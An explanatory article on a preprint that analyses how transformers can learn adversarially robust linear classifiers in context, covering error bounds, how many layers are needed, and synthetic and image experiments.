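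The first term reflects what the transformer learns across tasks, and the second what it learns about the new task from the prompt. Both T and N must grow for the bound to go to zero. The 1/N term matches the rate Dan and colleagues found for learning a single task from N samples. Adversarial examples appear only in pretraining.

The theorem assumes that pretraining finds the parameters with the lowest training loss within a size limit. Kumano shows that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent, finds them in the special case of a two-layer transformer where only one matrix, in the last layer, is trained. The weights that the transformer applies to the query then depend linearly on this matrix, which makes the problem convex. Training for time s adds a term of order 1/s to the bound. The proof also assumes that the parameters stay bounded during training. Deeper networks have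 no such guarantee.

### How many layers are enough

The transformer's output is linear in the query, so for each prompt it acts as a linear classifier. To be optimal, it has to compute the weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ in the task's rotated coordinates without inverting a matrix.

In the simplest construction, the first layer averages the labelled examples, which gives an estimate of μ. Each further layer can multiply by a matrix of second moments computed from the examples. With L layers, one obtains combinations of

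μ, Σμ, Σ²μ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ,

or equivalently a polynomial in Σ of degree at most L − 1, applied to μ. This polynomial must equal 1/(λ + τ) at every eigenvalue λ of Σ for which μ has a component in the corresponding eigenvectors. If there are r distinct eigenvalues of this kind, a polynomial of degree r − 1 can match all r values, and none of lower degree can. So r layers are enough.

The running example has two such eigenvalues, 1 and 0.04. For τ = 0.2, the optimal weights are 4.31μ − 3.47Σμ. Two layers can produce this combination, but one layer can produce only a multiple of μ.

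The theorem assumes L ≥ r, which is sufficient but not necessary. Earlier layers can also transform the examples that later layers use, which raises the degree faster. Two layers can produce some polynomials of degree three, and in Kumano's experiment a two-layer transformer came close to the optimum with r = 10.

### Why standard pretraining is not enough

A transformer pretrained without an adversary learns the best rule for clean queries, which has weights Σ⁻¹μ. If r = 1, Σ⁻¹μ is also the robust Bayes direction. If r is at least 2, the two directions differ for every positive budget below ‖μ‖₂. For these budgets, the excess robust error is the same positive value for every task, however large T and N are. With the μ and Σ of the running example and ε = 0.5, this excess is 7.2 percentage points.

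Adversarial pretraining, by contrast, makes the transformer less accurate on clean queries when r is at least 2. In the same example, its error on these queries is 0.47% instead of 0.07%.

The adversarially pretrained transformer may also need more examples in its prompt. Kumano considers means of length proportional to √d, a covariance whose eigenvalues stay between fixed bounds, and an ℓ2 budget that is smaller than ‖μ‖₂ by a bounded amount. For large d, one example is then enough to get within a fixed distance of the lowest standard error, but getting equally close to the lowest robust error takes a number of examples proportional to √d.

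With d = 10,000, Σ = I, ‖μ‖₂ = 100 and a budget of 98, the lowest robust error is 2.3%. After one example, the averaging classifier, which a transformer of any depth can implement, makes almost no errors on unattacked data, but its robust error is nearly 100%. The robust error falls to 15.5% after 50 examples, 6.6% after 100 and 2.6% after 1,000. The attack removes almost all of the signal, so a small error in the classifier's direction loses the rest. With a budget of 50, one example would also be enough for robust accuracy, so the √d comes from the assumption that the budget nearly cancels the means.

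### The synthetic test and the image test

Kumano tested the theory with d = 100, r = 10 and ε = 0.08 (an ℓ2 budget of 0.8 in the notation used here). Ten features had means from 0.1 to 1 and different variances, and the other 90 had mean zero and almost no variance. Because the tasks were symmetric, each layer had only four trainable numbers. With 40,000 tasks and 100,000 examples per prompt, the ten-layer transformer essentially reached the robust Bayes error after adversarial pretraining, and its weights had nearly the optimal direction. The transformer stayed far from the optimum after standard pretraining.

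A second experiment used 1,000 tasks and shorter prompts. The table gives accuracies on clean and attacked queries:

| Examples per prompt | Standard pretraining, clean | Standard pretraining, attacked | Adversarial pretraining, clean | Adversarial pretraining, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

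For this μ and Σ, the robust Bayes classifier is 77.8% accurate under attack and 94.3% accurate on clean points, so the transformers with adversarial pretraining came within 0.3 percentage points of both. The standard Bayes classifier is 5.4% accurate under attack. The transformers with standard pretraining did better than that because they had not fully learned the standard Bayes rule.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to tell apart pairs of image classes. Each prompt contained 50 examples of each class, and the test classes did not appear in pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%.

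The robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is barely useful, since guessing between two classes gives 50%. The adversary changed each image's principal components, a compressed representation of the image, instead of its pixels. The accuracies under attack also depend on the attack algorithms used, and a stronger attack could lower them.

The guarantee for new tasks depends on all tasks sharing μ and Σ up to rotation. The correct τ is then the same for every task, and the transformer can store it in its parameters. If a new task had means twice as long, the correct τ would be different, and the theorem does not guarantee that the transformer would adjust. Kumano names tasks with different means or covariances, and data that are not Gaussian, as open problems. The paper is a preprint from October 2026. It states that generative AI tools helped formulate the mathematical claims and supplied critical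 ingredients of the proofs, and that a human checked all of them.
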